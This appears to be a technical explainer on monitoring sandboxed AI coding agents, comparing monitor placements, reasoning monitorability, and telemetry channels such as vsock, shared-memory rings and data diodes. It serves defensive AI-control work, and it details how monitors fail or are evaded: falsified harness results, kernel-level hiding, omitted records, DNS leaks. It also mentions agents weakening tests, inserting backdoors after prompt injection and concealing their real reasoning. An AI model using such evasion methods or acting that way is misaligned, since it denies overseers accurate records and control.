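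The German technology site Hardwareluxx, in *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* ("NVIDIA monitors NVIDIA"), likewise considers it an open question whether Sentry can reliably detect and prevent all unwanted behaviour. It also observes that NVIDIA supplies both the hardware that runs the agents and the hardware that monitors them. For that reason, outside testing would be particularly useful. By 21 October, NVIDIA had said the design was available, and Help Net Security had reported that the banks BBVA and Santander were exploring it.

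### The model-serving side

The service that runs the model can monitor the agent without adding anything to the agent's machine. It already receives the user's request, the tool calls the model proposes, and the results the harness returns. It may also have access to the reasoning the model writes before it answers. For the coding agent, that reasoning would probably include why it chose the package and what it expected to download. A service that runs many agents could also compare their sessions and detect the same suspicious plan in several.

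This position therefore doesn't fit the pattern Garfinkel and Rosenblum described. It is far from the watched machine, but its record is close to the agent's stated purpose. The record is incomplete in a different way, because it covers only messages to and from the model. If the package opens a connection by itself, those messages may not mention it. The model's stated reasons may also be a poor guide to what it will do.

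An attacker can mislead this monitor by taking over the harness, without breaking into the service, because a compromised harness can report that a failed test passed or leave out a command's output. An agent can also shift part of its planning to a model that another company runs. The first service would then see that model's work only if the results came back through the harness.

A customer who rents the model also has a problem getting access to the record, because the company that runs the service holds the logs and decides what to share. Sentry sits on the path to the model, so it gives the customer a similar view on hardware the customer controls.

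### A physical sensor

ClawGuard, the radio system that Gan and colleagues built, uses the fact that a computer's electrical activity changes with its work and produces faint radio signals. The paper approximates the power that drives these signals as

*P* ≈ α*CV*²*f*,

where α is the share of the circuit that is switching, *C* is its effective capacitance, *V* is the voltage and *f* is the operating frequency. Compressing a log and querying a database use the processor, memory and disk differently, so they produce different patterns over several seconds.

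For the main tests, the researchers placed two radio receivers about 2 cm from a laptop, intending one to follow the processor and the other the memory. The software divides each recording into overlapping half-second windows and reduces each window to 320 measurements. It then corrects for temperature and other drift, labels each window as background, normal or attack, and combines the labels into a verdict on the whole recording. The short windows matter because an attack may occupy only a small part of a longer task.

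The researchers collected 12,232 recordings of 16 ordinary actions and 22 attacks. They tested the detector on 1,650 attack recordings and 10,150 normal ones. At the chosen setting, it caught every attack and raised a false alarm on 1.16% of the normal recordings, or about 118. It scored 0.9945 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a detector ranks attacks above normal activity.

Gan and colleagues then found a flaw in this result. The signal at one of the two radio frequencies partly reflected how the laptop adjusted its processor speed, rather than the work it was doing. They surveyed frequencies from 1 to 3,000 MHz, picked two better ones and made new recordings over 98 minutes. Accuracy fell to 88.3%. The detector caught 90.3% of attacks but also labelled 30% of the background recordings as attacks.

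Even this second test is easier than real use. It covers only 14 of the 22 attacks because the others did not yield enough usable data. The new recordings contain attacks and idle periods but no ordinary agent tasks, so the test does not measure how well the corrected system can tell an attack from a legitimate software installation.

ClawGuard is ultimately meant to infer the agent's workflow and compare it with a trusted copy of the plan, which would reveal added, missing or reordered steps. The paper describes this comparison but does not evaluate it at scale, and the results for recognising individual actions suggest it would be difficult. The classifier scored 0.894 out of 1 with three possible actions but only 0.146 with 16. The signals contained roughly 18 times as much information about a recording's collection cycle as about the agent's action.

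The tests also used event records from the agent's own software to mark when each action took place. The researchers used these records only to label and align the recordings, but a real deployment would need a trusted schedule from another source.

For the coding agent, the receivers might pick up bursts of processor and memory activity during the installation. They could not identify the package, the edited file or the server's address, and an upload might look much like a download.

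No program on the laptop can switch the receivers off, but an attacker can try to change what they pick up. Gan and colleagues discuss malicious programs that imitate a normal pattern, run in bursts shorter than half a second or alter the processor's speed. They do not consider attackers who can tamper with the receivers. The system may also miss new kinds of attack, because methods that looked for unusual activity without learning from known attacks did little better than chance. It works less well on other devices and on other days unless someone recalibrates it. For now, it is better used as a second check on an important machine than as the main monitor.

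### Comparing the places

Combining monitors in two places is most useful when they miss different things. Suppose the supervisor records a connection to an unfamiliar server, but the model-serving side has no record of a command that would explain it. The operator would have reason to suspect the new package, and a kernel sensor could show which process opened the connection. Two monitors in the same trust domain would add detail, but an attacker could disable both at once.

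The last column of the table assumes that the operator has configured each monitor correctly and left no route around it.

| Place | What it can record of the example | What it misses | What an attacker must control to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness hook | The commands and the edit, with the agent's stated purpose | What the commands do once they start | The account that runs the harness |
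| Guest kernel | Programs, file changes and connections, with the process behind each | The agent's purpose and most encrypted contents | The guest's kernel or an administrator account |
| Supervisor or egress proxy | Requests to the package index and outside server, with contents if it can decrypt them | The edit and other activity inside the sandbox | The supervisor, its policy or the barrier around the sandbox |
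| Hypervisor | Network packets and disk writes | Commands, processes and file names, unless it interprets the guest's memory | The hypervisor or the host |
| DPU | Messages to and from the model, and other traffic that leaves through the card | Most activity inside the server, apart from what it can learn from memory | The DPU's software or the system that manages it |
| Model-serving side | The model's proposals and the results that the harness reports | Actions that no message to the model mentions | The harness, to falsify results, or the service itself |
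| Physical sensor | Rough patterns of processor and memory activity | Names, addresses, contents and purpose | The pattern of the machine's activity, or the receivers themselves |

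## How does an outside monitor work out what the agent is doing?

Suppose the coding agent opens a file in the project, writes 40 bytes to it and closes it. The write might correct the faulty line that made the test fail, change the test so that it passes no matter what the code does, or add a harmful command to the script that runs on the next upload. In all three cases the program can make the same system call, passing a number identifying the open file, the location of the new text in memory, and the text's length. The call alone doesn't show whether the edit is the assigned fix or sabotage.

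A monitor outside the guest faces a semantic gap at two levels. It has to turn raw memory or network traffic into processes, files and connections, and also relate those processes and files to the task. Researchers worked on the first problem long before coding agents existed. Zheng and colleagues use the term for the second, the gap between what an agent intends and what its programs do. In their example, an agent tidying up code reads a malicious instruction on a web page and inserts a backdoor. A log of tool calls would show that a script ran successfully, and a system log would show that a shell wrote to a file, but neither would show that anything had gone wrong.

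### Turning raw memory into a process list

A hypervisor can read all of an ordinary guest's memory, but the bytes carry no labels. Somewhere among them, the guest's kernel keeps a record of each process, which Linux calls a *task_struct*. It holds details such as the process's number and owner, with pointers to related records. *SoK* describes the usual way to find these records, which works roughly as follows:

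1. The monitor obtains a *profile* of the guest's kernel. The profile gives the position of each field within each type of record, along with the addresses of a few fixed landmarks.
2. The monitor finds the guest's page tables, which translate the kernel's addresses into locations in physical memory. A processor register holds their starting point.
3. It goes to the landmark for the first process record.
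4. It reads the fields it needs, follows a pointer to the next record, and repeats this until it returns to the start.

The arithmetic is simple. Let *M*[*x*] be the value stored at address *x*, let *a*ᵢ be the address of the *i*th process record, and let δ be the position of a field within the record. The monitor reads a field as *M*[*a*ᵢ + δ]. Linux links the records through a field inside each one, so the next record starts at

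*a*ᵢ₊₁ = *M*[*a*ᵢ + δₙₑₓₜ] − δₙₑₓₜ.

If the profile has the wrong value for δₙₑₓₜ, the monitor jumps to an unrelated part of memory. If another position is wrong, the monitor may report part of a pointer as a user number.

Keeping profiles correct takes continual work. According to *SoK* (2014), the process record in one version of Linux had more than 50 fields, and a typical running kernel had 29,488 core records of 231 types. A new version of Linux came out every two or three months, and any release could change the layout, as could a different compiler. Most research has therefore moved from handwritten profiles to ones that software derives from source code or from a running system.

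Volatility, an open-source tool for analysing memory, comes with profiles for many systems. *A High-performance Real-time Container File Monitoring Approach Based on Virtual Machine Introspection* (2025) describes a monitor that starts from the values of processor registers at the moment a file is accessed and uses these profiles to identify the program and user responsible. *Bridging the Semantic Gap in Virtual Machine Introspection and Forensic Memory Analysis* (2025) instead proposes training classifiers to recognise structures in raw memory, beginning with memory from OpenSSH, a remote-login program.

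Even with a correct profile, the list of processes may be incomplete. Searches in the systems that *SoK* covers took from tens of milliseconds to several minutes, so most tools search at intervals and may miss a process that starts and ends between two searches. The kernel also changes its records during a search, and a monitor that reads a half-finished change may raise a false alarm. Pausing the guest during the search avoids this but interrupts its work.

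### When the guest alters its own records

A correct profile helps only while the guest's kernel keeps its records as the profile describes. *SoK* therefore calls the engineering problem of interpreting an honest guest's memory the *weak* semantic gap, and the security problem of interpreting a hostile guest's memory the *strong* semantic gap. It describes the weak gap as largely solved and the strong gap as open.

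A hostile kernel can make a monitor's process list wrong by changing the records the monitor reads. Linux, for example, uses separate structures to list processes and to schedule them, so malicious software in the kernel can leave a running process out of the list. A monitor can compare these structures for mismatches. It can also search all of memory for data laid out like a process record, or check whether the page tables in use belong to the process that the kernel lists as running.

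A kernel can also change the layout of the records, so that the monitor reads the wrong fields. The main defence is to stop anyone from altering the kernel's code. Some hypervisors do this by making each page of kernel memory writable or executable but never both, and allowing only approved modules to load.

These defences make hiding harder but don't rule it out. To catch every altered record, the monitor's designer would have to know in advance every relationship that should hold among hundreds of types of data. *SeqShield* (2026) reports that some earlier detectors for Windows found malware that redirects the kernel's functions but missed malware that changes the kernel's data directly.

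More recent work removes some of the assumptions. Qu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *RealmEye*, locate the kernel's structures by starting from a processor register, so their monitor doesn't need to trust a profile that someone else supplies. In tests on a simulated Arm machine, it detected two changes by Diamorphine, a real piece of malicious software that hides in the Linux kernel. Diamorphine had concealed a process and altered the table that directs system calls. This is a useful result, but success against one known program does not close the strong gap. (Qu and colleagues put their monitor in trusted firmware because an ordinary hypervisor cannot read a confidential virtual machine's memory.)

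The weak gap is more relevant to the developer with a failing test. An agent without administrator rights normally can't alter the kernel's records, so a monitor with the right profile should get an accurate list. If the agent controls the kernel, the operator should check the list against other sources, such as the traffic that left the machine.

### DOCA Argus

NVIDIA sells a current version of this technique, DOCA Argus, which runs on a BlueField DPU and reads the server's memory through *direct memory access*, which lets a device read memory without help from the main processor. *SoK* describes an older research system, Copilot, in which an add-in card copied a machine's memory to a second machine. The second machine mainly checked whether the kernel's code and certain pointers had changed, while Argus interprets far more of what it reads.

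According to NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide*, Argus identifies the server's Linux kernel, applies a matching profile, and decodes selected regions of memory into processes, threads, files and connections. It then compares this activity with the operator's rules and sends events and alerts. If no ready-made profile exists, Argus can generate one. In an earlier edition of the guide, NVIDIA told administrators who had to make profiles by hand to remake them after each kernel update. Argus sends an error message when no profile fits. An operator should treat that message as a loss of monitoring, because Argus cannot interpret memory without a valid profile.

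In the running example, Argus could report each program that the installation starts, with its command line and a cryptographic fingerprint of its file. If the agent runs in a container, Argus can also raise a high-severity alert when a program or library runs that was not in the container's original image. NVIDIA reasons that containers made from the same image should behave alike. This assumption suits a service that does the same job all day better than a coding agent, which installs packages and compiles new programs as part of its work. The alert would probably fire during legitimate tasks unless the operator approved the new software in advance.

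The edit would produce a medium-severity alert when the program closed the file. The alert identifies the process and the file, gives the file's new fingerprint, and warns only that the contents might have changed. A correct fix and a sabotaged test would therefore produce the same kind of alert with different fingerprints. An operator with an approved version of the file could compare fingerprints, but a new edit usually has no approved version.

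Argus can also record the process, the addresses at both ends of the connection and the number of bytes sent each way. The byte counts can help distinguish downloading sample data from uploading the source code, because the download should mostly receive data and the upload should mostly send it. Operators can set separate alert thresholds for the two directions. The counts would not help detect a small secret being sent out, because it takes up no more room than an ordinary request.

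NVIDIA describes the server's memory as "the authoritative source of truth for system activity" and claims that detection remains intact even if the operating system is compromised. This is reasonable for Argus's own code, which runs on separate hardware, but less convincing for its conclusions, because a compromised kernel can write false information into the memory that Argus reads. Argus has a high-severity alert for hidden processes, but the guide does not explain how Argus finds them or how often it succeeds.

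Argus also needs the server's memory hardware to let the card read memory, and the guide explains how to set this in the server's boot configuration. Administrators choose the delay between scans and cap the number of processes, files and threads that Argus follows. Argus sends a message when it reaches a cap, so administrators know it may be missing some.

A monitor on a DPU can inspect the host as well as its guests, which is an advantage over a monitor in the hypervisor. *BlueGuard*, a paper by Orenbach, Ailabouni and colleagues, most of them NVIDIA staff, points out that existing introspection systems cannot inspect the hypervisor itself. If an agent broke out of its virtual machine, a monitor on the DPU might still record what it did on the host.

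### Joining the model's messages to system calls

A complete list of processes and files still leaves the purpose of the edit unclear. AgentSight, the sensor that Zheng and colleagues built, looks for the purpose in the agent's messages to and from its model. It works in four steps:

1. It copies the messages from the encryption library and reassembles replies that arrive in pieces.
2. It records system activity, such as programs starting, files opening and connections. A filter in the kernel keeps only events from the agent and from processes descended from it.
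3. It links each reply from the model to the events that seem to follow from it.
4. It gives the combined record to another language model, with instructions to act as a security analyst. That model returns an explanation and a confidence score.

The linking step uses three clues. *Process lineage* shows whether the agent started the process, directly or through other programs. *Timing* shows whether the event came soon after the model's reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds. *Argument matching* shows whether file names, web addresses or commands from the reply appear in the system calls that follow.

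All three clues would fit a simple edit, because the model's reply names the file and one of the agent's processes opens it a moment later. If the new package changed a different file during a long installation, AgentSight could still trace the change to the agent by lineage. But the change might come too late for the timing window, and the model's reply might never have mentioned the file. The analyst model would then have an action with no stated reason, which is worth investigating even though installers often make such changes legitimately.

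Zheng and colleagues tried AgentSight in three cases. The first was the attack with a hidden instruction. The agent's task was to build a C program, and the instruction made sending the system file look like part of the build. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The analyst model gave the trace a high attack score because the agent's actions did not fit its stated goal.

The other two cases concerned wasted effort. In one, a research agent kept calling a web search tool with the wrong arguments and got an error each time. The analyst model identified the repeated tool error as the cause. In the other, six agents worked together on a software project and produced 3,153 events after merging. In the record, some agents were waiting for files that others had locked, which suggested that clearer roles could save time.

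The attack case shows why both kinds of record are useful. The system calls showed a file leaving the machine, and the messages showed that the agent was supposed to be building a program. However, Zheng and colleagues didn't report how often the analyst model raises false alarms on ordinary work, so we can't tell from these cases whether an operator could rely on its scores. Their claim that the three clues "definitively" establish causes is also too strong, because an event can closely follow a reply and use the same file name without being caused by it.

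### Labels that travel with files

Bao and colleagues argue that AgentSight's links fail when an action happens much later or in a process that the agent did not start. Their own sensor, AgentLoupe, uses identifiers as labels instead of inferring the link afterwards. These labels travel with the files the agent writes, from a process to the processes it starts, and through a network socket to a process that receives the data.

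AgentLoupe stores the labels in its eBPF programs' kernel tables, so the labels remain after the agent exits. In the running example, suppose the agent changes the upload script on Monday and the developer runs it on Tuesday. AgentSight would have no process lineage to follow, and its timing window would have closed. AgentLoupe could link Tuesday's upload to Monday's prompt through the label on the script.

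With this method, labels can spread too far. If the agent writes to a shared file that many programs read, all of them may receive its label, and the label soon stops being useful for telling them apart. AgentLoupe limits the spread by starting a new label for each independent prompt and linking it to the old one. It also refuses to replace a newer label with an older one or to carry labels directly from one session into another. It records the transfers it refuses, so an investigator can still follow the connection between sessions.

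Like AgentSight, AgentLoupe passes its traces to an analyst model. In Bao and colleagues' two demonstrations, that model reported the scheduled-script attack with a confidence of 0.95 and the two-session attack, which produced 126 log entries, with 0.90. These scores are the model's own estimates, and Bao and colleagues have not measured their accuracy.

A label shows that information could have passed from a prompt to a process through a particular file, but not that the prompt caused everything the process then did. For the upload script, AgentLoupe shows an investigator which change and which prompt to read, but the investigator would still need to compare the change with what the developer asked for.

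Both sensors bridge the semantic gap better than a hypervisor or a DPU can, but they are only as trustworthy as the kernel they run in.

### What encryption hides from a proxy

A proxy outside the guest doesn't depend on the guest's kernel, but most of the traffic it carries uses TLS (Transport Layer Security), the standard encryption for web connections. A proxy that simply passes TLS traffic along can record where it goes and how much data moves. To read the contents, the proxy has to *inspect* the connection, which usually works like this:

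1. The agent's program starts an encrypted connection to the outside server, and the proxy answers in the server's place.
2. The proxy presents a certificate in the server's name. The operator has set up the guest to trust the authority that signed it.
3. The proxy decrypts the request, records it and checks it against the rules.
4. If the rules allow the request, the proxy opens its own encrypted connection to the real server and passes the request on. The reply comes back the same way.

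| Detail of the connection | Proxy without inspection | Proxy with inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Address, port, timing and amount of data | Yes | Yes |
| Server name | Usually | Yes |
| File or page requested, and whether the request reads or writes | No | Yes |
| Contents | No | Yes, unless a program encrypted them separately |
| Program in the guest that made the request | No | Not reliably, without a report from the guest |

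For the package installation, a proxy without inspection could record that the agent downloaded three megabytes from the package index. With inspection, it could also record the package's name and version and keep a copy of the file for scanning. That would help an investigator who later learned that one version of the package was malicious.

Inspection makes the proxy a more valuable target, because the proxy handles passwords and private data in readable form. Some programs accept only a particular certificate and will refuse to connect through the proxy, so the operator must either block those programs or let their traffic through unread.

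AgentSight and AgentLoupe avoid these problems by copying messages inside the guest. Zheng and colleagues consider this more efficient and easier to manage than a proxy. A proxy is still the better choice for an operator who distrusts the guest. If every connection has to pass through the proxy, an agent cannot avoid inspection by using a different encryption library.

### The model's written reasoning

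The reasoning a model writes before it answers or calls a tool may be the most direct evidence of its purpose available to the service that runs it. Before the 40-byte write, the model might write that a function returns the wrong date format and needs fixing, or that the quickest way to finish is to make the test pass whether or not the function is fixed. A monitor that read the second explanation could stop the edit before it happened.

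Some services send the customer only a summary of the agent's reasoning, or none of it. A proxy or a sensor in the guest can copy only what the service sends, so a customer's monitor may have less of the reasoning to work with than the provider's own monitor.

*Monitorability* means how well a reader of a model's reasoning can detect or predict the model's behaviour. It depends on whether the model writes down the considerations that affect its actions and whether the reader can understand them. A model can reach a decision without writing down the real reason, or give a plausible reason that had little influence. Monitorability can therefore differ between models. OpenAI has stated that it fell in GPT-6 Astra, its 2026 flagship model.

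Because of this decline, a monitor that worked well on an older model's reasoning may miss more misbehavior when the operator upgrades to a newer model, even if nobody has changed the monitor. The operator should therefore retest the monitor on each new model, using tasks where the testers already know whether the agent misbehaved.

Reasoning is also more useful as evidence of a problem than as evidence of good behaviour. If the agent writes that it will disable a test to save time, the operator has good reason to examine the edit, but an edit could still be wrong even when the reasoning describes an honest fix. In this example, the developer can check the result without knowing the agent's purpose, by reading the changed lines and running the original test on the new code. That check would expose a weakened test, but it might not expose a harmful command in the upload script, which the test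 never runs.

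## How does telemetry leave the sandbox?

Software in the guest can record telemetry about the sandbox and send it out, or a component outside can record an action when it crosses a mediation point. When the coding agent fetches its sample data, for example, a sensor in the guest might report that a script contacted the server, while a proxy outside would write its own record as it opened the connection. A hostile guest can send a false report or none at all, but it can't use the proxy without the proxy recording the connection. Telemetry from a mediation point therefore doesn't require trusting the guest, though it covers only actions that have to pass that point.

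The receiver still has to trust the guest even when the guest's reports are signed. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Pathak and Jain, 2026) describes a system in which every agent signs its records with a key stored in a security chip. The receiver can reject records that someone else forged or altered in transit. But an attacker who controls the agent can get the chip to sign a false record, or produce no record at all.

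Some telemetry falls between the two kinds. gVisor is an open-source sandbox that runs programs on its own kernel, the Sentry, instead of giving them direct access to the host's. gVisor's *Runtime Monitoring* says that the Sentry can report every system call to a process outside the sandbox. The agent's programs can't make a system call without the Sentry, so its reports are better evidence than the agent's own log. However, the Sentry routinely handles hostile requests, and gVisor's threat model assumes that an attacker has already exploited it, so a monitor should treat its messages as possibly false or malicious.

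### Sockets, shared memory and direct reads

A *vsock* is a two-way connection between a virtual machine and its host that doesn't need a network card. Each machine has a number, and the *virtio vsock* specification reserves number 2 for the host. A program in the virtual machine reaches the host by connecting to that number and a port.

The guest can attack whatever software receives this traffic. According to QEMU's *RFE*, a feature request for the QEMU virtual machine software, QEMU makes its guests reachable through the host's kernel. Firecracker, a program for running very small virtual machines, instead maps the guest's connections to Unix sockets, which link programs on one machine. A bug in QEMU's route could therefore give a hostile guest control of the host's kernel, while a bug in Firecracker's route would first give it control of an ordinary process. In both cases, the guest can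 also attack the program that finally reads the messages.

A *shared-memory ring* is a block of memory that the guest and the monitor can both access, divided into slots that they use in rotation. The guest fills the next free slot and moves a marker forward, then the monitor empties the slot and moves its own marker. Most vsocks already run on such rings, and using one directly avoids the socket software. Abdollahi and colleagues measured, on a development board, 4.1 to 13.5 Gbit/s for a vsock over memory shared by two confidential virtual machines.

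The guest can change a record in the ring after the monitor checks it but before the monitor uses it. Copying each record into private memory before checking it prevents this. The monitor's marker also passes a little information back to the guest. The guest needs the marker to know which slots are free, but it can also time the marker's movement to tell how busy the monitor is. Letting the guest overwrite old slots without consulting the marker would avoid this, but records would be lost whenever the monitor fell behind.

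Some monitors don't need the guest to send anything. A device such as a DPU can read the server's memory directly, as NVIDIA's Argus does. The link is fast, so the delay between scans limits what the monitor captures. A hostile kernel can fill the memory with malformed structures, which puts the code that interprets it at risk. The monitor may also have a path back into the server, because a device with direct access to memory can usually write as well as read unless the server's memory hardware forbids it.

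### A link that carries data only outward

A *data diode* is a network link whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. Commercial versions can cost more than $100,000. Story and den Besten (2026), in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, built one from parts that cost about $70:

1. A converter on the sending side turns the network signal into light.
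2. A splitter divides the light between two fibres.
3. One fibre runs to a second converter, on the receiving side.
4. The other fibre returns to the sending converter, because the connection does not start unless that converter receives a signal.
5. Nothing connects to the transmitting port of the receiving converter, which the researchers covered with tape.

No bug or attack on the receiving computer can make it send data back over this link. A firewall can't guarantee this, because an attacker who takes it over can change its rules.

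When the diode carries telemetry from a sandbox to a monitor, the monitor's rules and findings can't reach the agent over the link, even if the agent has taken over the monitor. Nobody on the monitor's side can attack the sandbox through the link either. But the diode doesn't protect the monitor from a malicious record, because the record travels in the permitted direction.

The price of a one-way link is that the receiver can't ask for a lost packet again. To find out how often this matters, Story and den Besten sent 1 gigabit of random data across their diode 10,000 times in each of many configurations. On Linux, 99.99% of the lost packets had reached the receiving computer, only to find its buffer full because the program was reading too slowly. If data arrives at a rate *r*ᵢₙ and the program removes it at *r*ₒᵤₜ, a buffer of size *B* fills after

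*t* = *B* / (*r*ᵢₙ − *r*ₒᵤₜ).

Linux's default buffer holds 213 kB, so at 500 Mbit/s a program that stops reading has about 3.4 milliseconds before it loses data. With the 8.4 MB buffer that programs on macOS may request, it has about 134 milliseconds.

Writing the data to its destination was enough to cause such a pause. When one thread did both the reading and the writing, only 32.62% of transfers at 500 Mbit/s arrived complete, compared with all of them when a second thread did the writing. Slowing the sender down did not always help, since 99.61% of the single-threaded program's transfers arrived complete at full speed.

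The losses also came in clusters, so a copy sent right after the original would often be lost with it. The researchers' own program, pydiode, numbers its packets, sends them in batches of 100 and repeats each batch. A second program, lidi, adds repair data that the receiver uses to reconstruct missing packets. Its default of 2% repair data was too little, but with 50% every transfer succeeded, though even 10,000 successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of about 3 in 10,000. At their fastest reliable settings, pydiode carried roughly 430 Mbit/s of useful data and lidi roughly 620 Mbit/s.

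That should be plenty for most agents. In Airlock's most file-intensive test run, the agent made 236,000 file requests. If each request produced a one-kilobyte record, pydiode could carry all the records in under five seconds.

A more serious limitation is that the monitor can't send anything back through the diode, so it can't hold an action until it reaches a verdict. Stopping the agent requires a separate channel, which is itself a path into the sandbox. An ordinary cable alongside the diode also breaks the one-way isolation. Story and den Besten's two test computers had a direct Ethernet connection so that one could control the other during the experiments, and a real deployment would have to do without it.

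| Channel | Direction | Capacity | Code exposed to hostile input | Path back into the guest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vsock | Both ways | 4.1 to 13.5 Gbit/s in Airlock's test | The host's end of the virtual device, and the program that reads the messages | Yes, on the same connection |
| Shared-memory ring | Records outward, the monitor's marker inward | Close to memory speed until the ring is full | The program that reads the ring | The marker and its timing |
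| Memory read by an outside device | Outward | Depends on how often the device scans | The program that interprets the memory | Yes, unless hardware restricts the device to reading |
| One-way link | Outward only | About 430 to 620 Mbit/s on the $70 hardware | The receiver's network software, and the program that reads the packets | None over the link |

### Push and pull

Telemetry can leave by *push*, where the sandbox's side sends each record as the event happens, or by *pull*, where the monitor requests it. gVisor supports both. To push system call events, the Sentry connects to a socket that the monitor has already opened and streams the events to it. The monitor writes to the socket only once, in an opening handshake that confirms the two sides can communicate, and then only reads. Other programs can pull running measurements by querying a gVisor server on the host for the current values.

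Push is better for events that matter individually, because each record leaves before the agent has much time to alter it. However, the sender controls how fast records arrive. gVisor lets a single monitor process serve every sandbox on a machine, which saves resources, but a flood of events from one sandbox might then delay the others' records. Jiang and colleagues found this weakness in audit systems whose processes all share one collector.

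If the monitor pulls telemetry from the sandbox, it sets the pace, and a flood of records is easier to contain. But pulling misses brief events, as a periodic memory scan does. If the records wait inside the guest, the agent can also change them before the monitor collects them, and the request may reveal the monitoring.

Polling also delays responses. The host program in Ghosh's Tracekit Box checks the signer for orders to pause or stop the virtual machine. It checks every 2 seconds during the first minute and every 15 seconds after that, so an agent may keep working for about 15 seconds after somebody orders it to stop.

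In Airlock, the supervisor opens every network connection between itself and the guest and accepts none from the guest. The agent's traffic still flows out over those connections, but a compromised guest can't probe the supervisor's virtual machine for other services.

### When records go missing

Numbering the records is the simplest way to notice a loss. If the monitor receives record *n* and then record *m*, it is missing *m* − *n* − 1 records. gVisor uses a running count instead. According to *package wire*, which documents the header on each of its messages, the header has a 32-bit field for the number of events that gVisor failed to write and had to drop. The field returns to zero after its maximum of about 4.3 billion, so a monitor should calculate the loss between two messages with counts *c*₁ and *c*₂ as

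(*c*₂ − *c*₁) mod 2³².

Neither method reveals a loss until another record arrives. If the records stop, the agent may be idle or the channel may have failed. *Heartbeats*, which are records written at regular intervals even when nothing happens, help distinguish these cases. Airlock's logging service writes one every ten seconds, so a much longer gap means something is wrong.

Sequence numbers and heartbeats can reveal records lost in transit, but not events that a hostile guest never reported, because the guest can number its remaining records without a gap and keep sending heartbeats. Pathak and Jain tried to detect such omissions statistically in a system of five agents that process online shopping orders. Their first method looked for unusually low numbers of events. It caught only 71% of omissions, because honest agents also go quiet between bursts of work. They then trained a model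 on 8,000 normal interactions to learn which records usually follow which, and to raise an alert when a sequence is too improbable. This method caught 92.3% of omissions. Most of those it missed involved retries and fallbacks absent from the training data. Omissions would probably be harder to detect with a coding agent, which improvises far more than an order-processing agent.

Losses also depend on what happens when a buffer fills up. The system can drop records or apply *back-pressure*, which slows the sender until there is room. Back-pressure preserves the records, but it needs a signal back to the sender, so a one-way link can't provide it. Designers can also make the system produce fewer records. Airlock logs every file that the agent creates, renames or deletes, but combines the reads and writes on each open file into one record. Unpacking a large archive then produces a handful of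 records rather than thousands.

Even when a buffer is working normally, an attacker who takes over the machine can destroy whatever is still in it. Airlock sends its file records to an outside ledger every two seconds, so an attacker who compromised the supervisor could erase only the last few seconds of them. It opens a new HTTPS connection only after the ledger has stored the record of it. The extra wait is reasonable because nobody can recall data once it has left the sandbox.

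Pathak and Jain compared fail-open and fail-closed handling. The system detected 98.7% of the attackers' forged records in either mode, but 18.4% of the attacks still got past the policy under fail-open handling, compared with 1.3% under fail-closed handling. Failing closed reduced the system's availability by 8.2%.

The results for omitted records were less favourable. In both modes, 7.7% of attacks succeeded, which is the share that the detector missed, and failing closed reduced availability by 11.5%. On those figures, shutting down over a suspected omission gave no extra protection. The better remedy for omissions is to move the record to a mediation point, where the guest cannot leave it out.

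An operator can make different choices for different operations and records. Pathak and Jain fail closed only for high-risk operations, about 18% of the total, and raise an alert for low-risk ones. Ghosh distinguishes between types of record. Losing the record of a password's use stops the virtual machine, but losing the record of how a command ended only adds to a count of losses. The system also stops writing individual records of blocked connections after 20 in a second and counts the rest, so an agent can't flood the log by repeatedly trying a forbidden address. If the host program crashes, the operator can neither export that job's record nor apply its changes. However, an operator can override these safeguards by starting the system without a signer, in which case it prints a warning and records nothing.

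### Following a job through Tracekit Box

Tracekit Box runs its virtual machines on Firecracker. They have no network card, so everything goes through a vsock with three open ports:

| Port | Who sends requests | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| 1024 | The host | Commands to run, requests for files and for the list of changes, and the order to shut down |
| 1025 | The guest | All outgoing web traffic, on its way to a proxy on the host |
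| 1026 | The guest | One request for the start-up settings, after which the host closes the port |

The signer, which has to approve each exit, listens on a Unix socket on the host that the guest has no route to.

If the developer starts the package installation from the host, the host program sends the signer the exact command, the folder it will run in, and any input known in advance. The host program sends the command to a helper program in the guest only if the signer approves it. That helper returns the result, so the record mixes both kinds of telemetry. The operator can be sure which command the host sent, but must rely on the guest's report of whether it succeeded.

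When the agent fetches its sample data, the connection goes through these steps:

1. The program's request travels over port 1025 to the proxy.
2. If the server's name is on the operator's list, the proxy looks up its address and refuses private addresses and those of the cloud provider's internal services.
3. The signer decides whether to allow the connection, and signs the decision.
4. If the name is not on the list, a person on the host has two minutes to approve it. Only then does the proxy look up and check the address.
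5. The proxy connects to the address it checked, so the name can't lead somewhere else in the meantime.
6. For an encrypted connection, the proxy confirms that the server name in the opening message matches the request before it forwards anything.

Delaying the lookup of unlisted domain names blocks one way to leak data. An agent could put stolen data in the name itself, and the lookup would send it to whoever runs that domain's name server. OpenAI's agent used the domain name system (DNS) to reach an outside chatbot.

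The edited file leaves the sandbox by a different route. When the virtual machine stops, the helper in the guest prepares a list of changes, which the host has no reason to trust and doesn't need to. When the developer decides to apply the changes, the host program checks that Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, reads the list exactly as the host program does. It then checks every file with the signer and writes the approved contents itself. If a hostile guest leaves a change off the list, that change never reaches the project. The developer must also explicitly approve changes to files that control automated jobs, such as the script that runs on the next upload.

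In a demonstration Ghosh published, seven commands led to 39 decisions about connections. One of those commands can set off a lot of activity beyond what the operator typed.

### What the tests found

All the test results come from Ghosh himself. Thirteen end-to-end checks passed on a machine with hardware virtualisation, taking 28.5 seconds in total, including the time to download and start the virtual machine. In the checks, the guest had no outside network interface, a package installation from an approved index worked, and a connection to an unlisted site failed when nobody approved it. The signer also refused a command that would have shut it down. Each check covers one typical case, so together they show that the exits work as designed, but not that they would withstand a determined attacker.

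Ghosh tests the parsers more rigorously with *fuzzing*, in which a program generates huge numbers of odd inputs to find any that the software handles wrongly. Each of his 15 fuzz targets checks a property that must always hold, such as that the command the signer reads is exactly the command that runs. Fuzzing found nine faults, six of them in the proxy, and Ghosh reports that he has fixed them all.

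The worst fault could have exposed passwords. The guest holds only a placeholder for each password, which the proxy replaces with the real value in requests to an approved server. A malformed request could have sent the real password to a different server, while the signed record named only the approved one. Recording at a mediation point therefore avoids relying on the guest's honesty, but the record is reliable only if the outside software interprets hostile input correctly. There may be more faults, since the system is new and nine have already been found.

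Ghosh has not yet tested the system with a capable agent instructed to escape, and has not measured how much the system slows an agent down.

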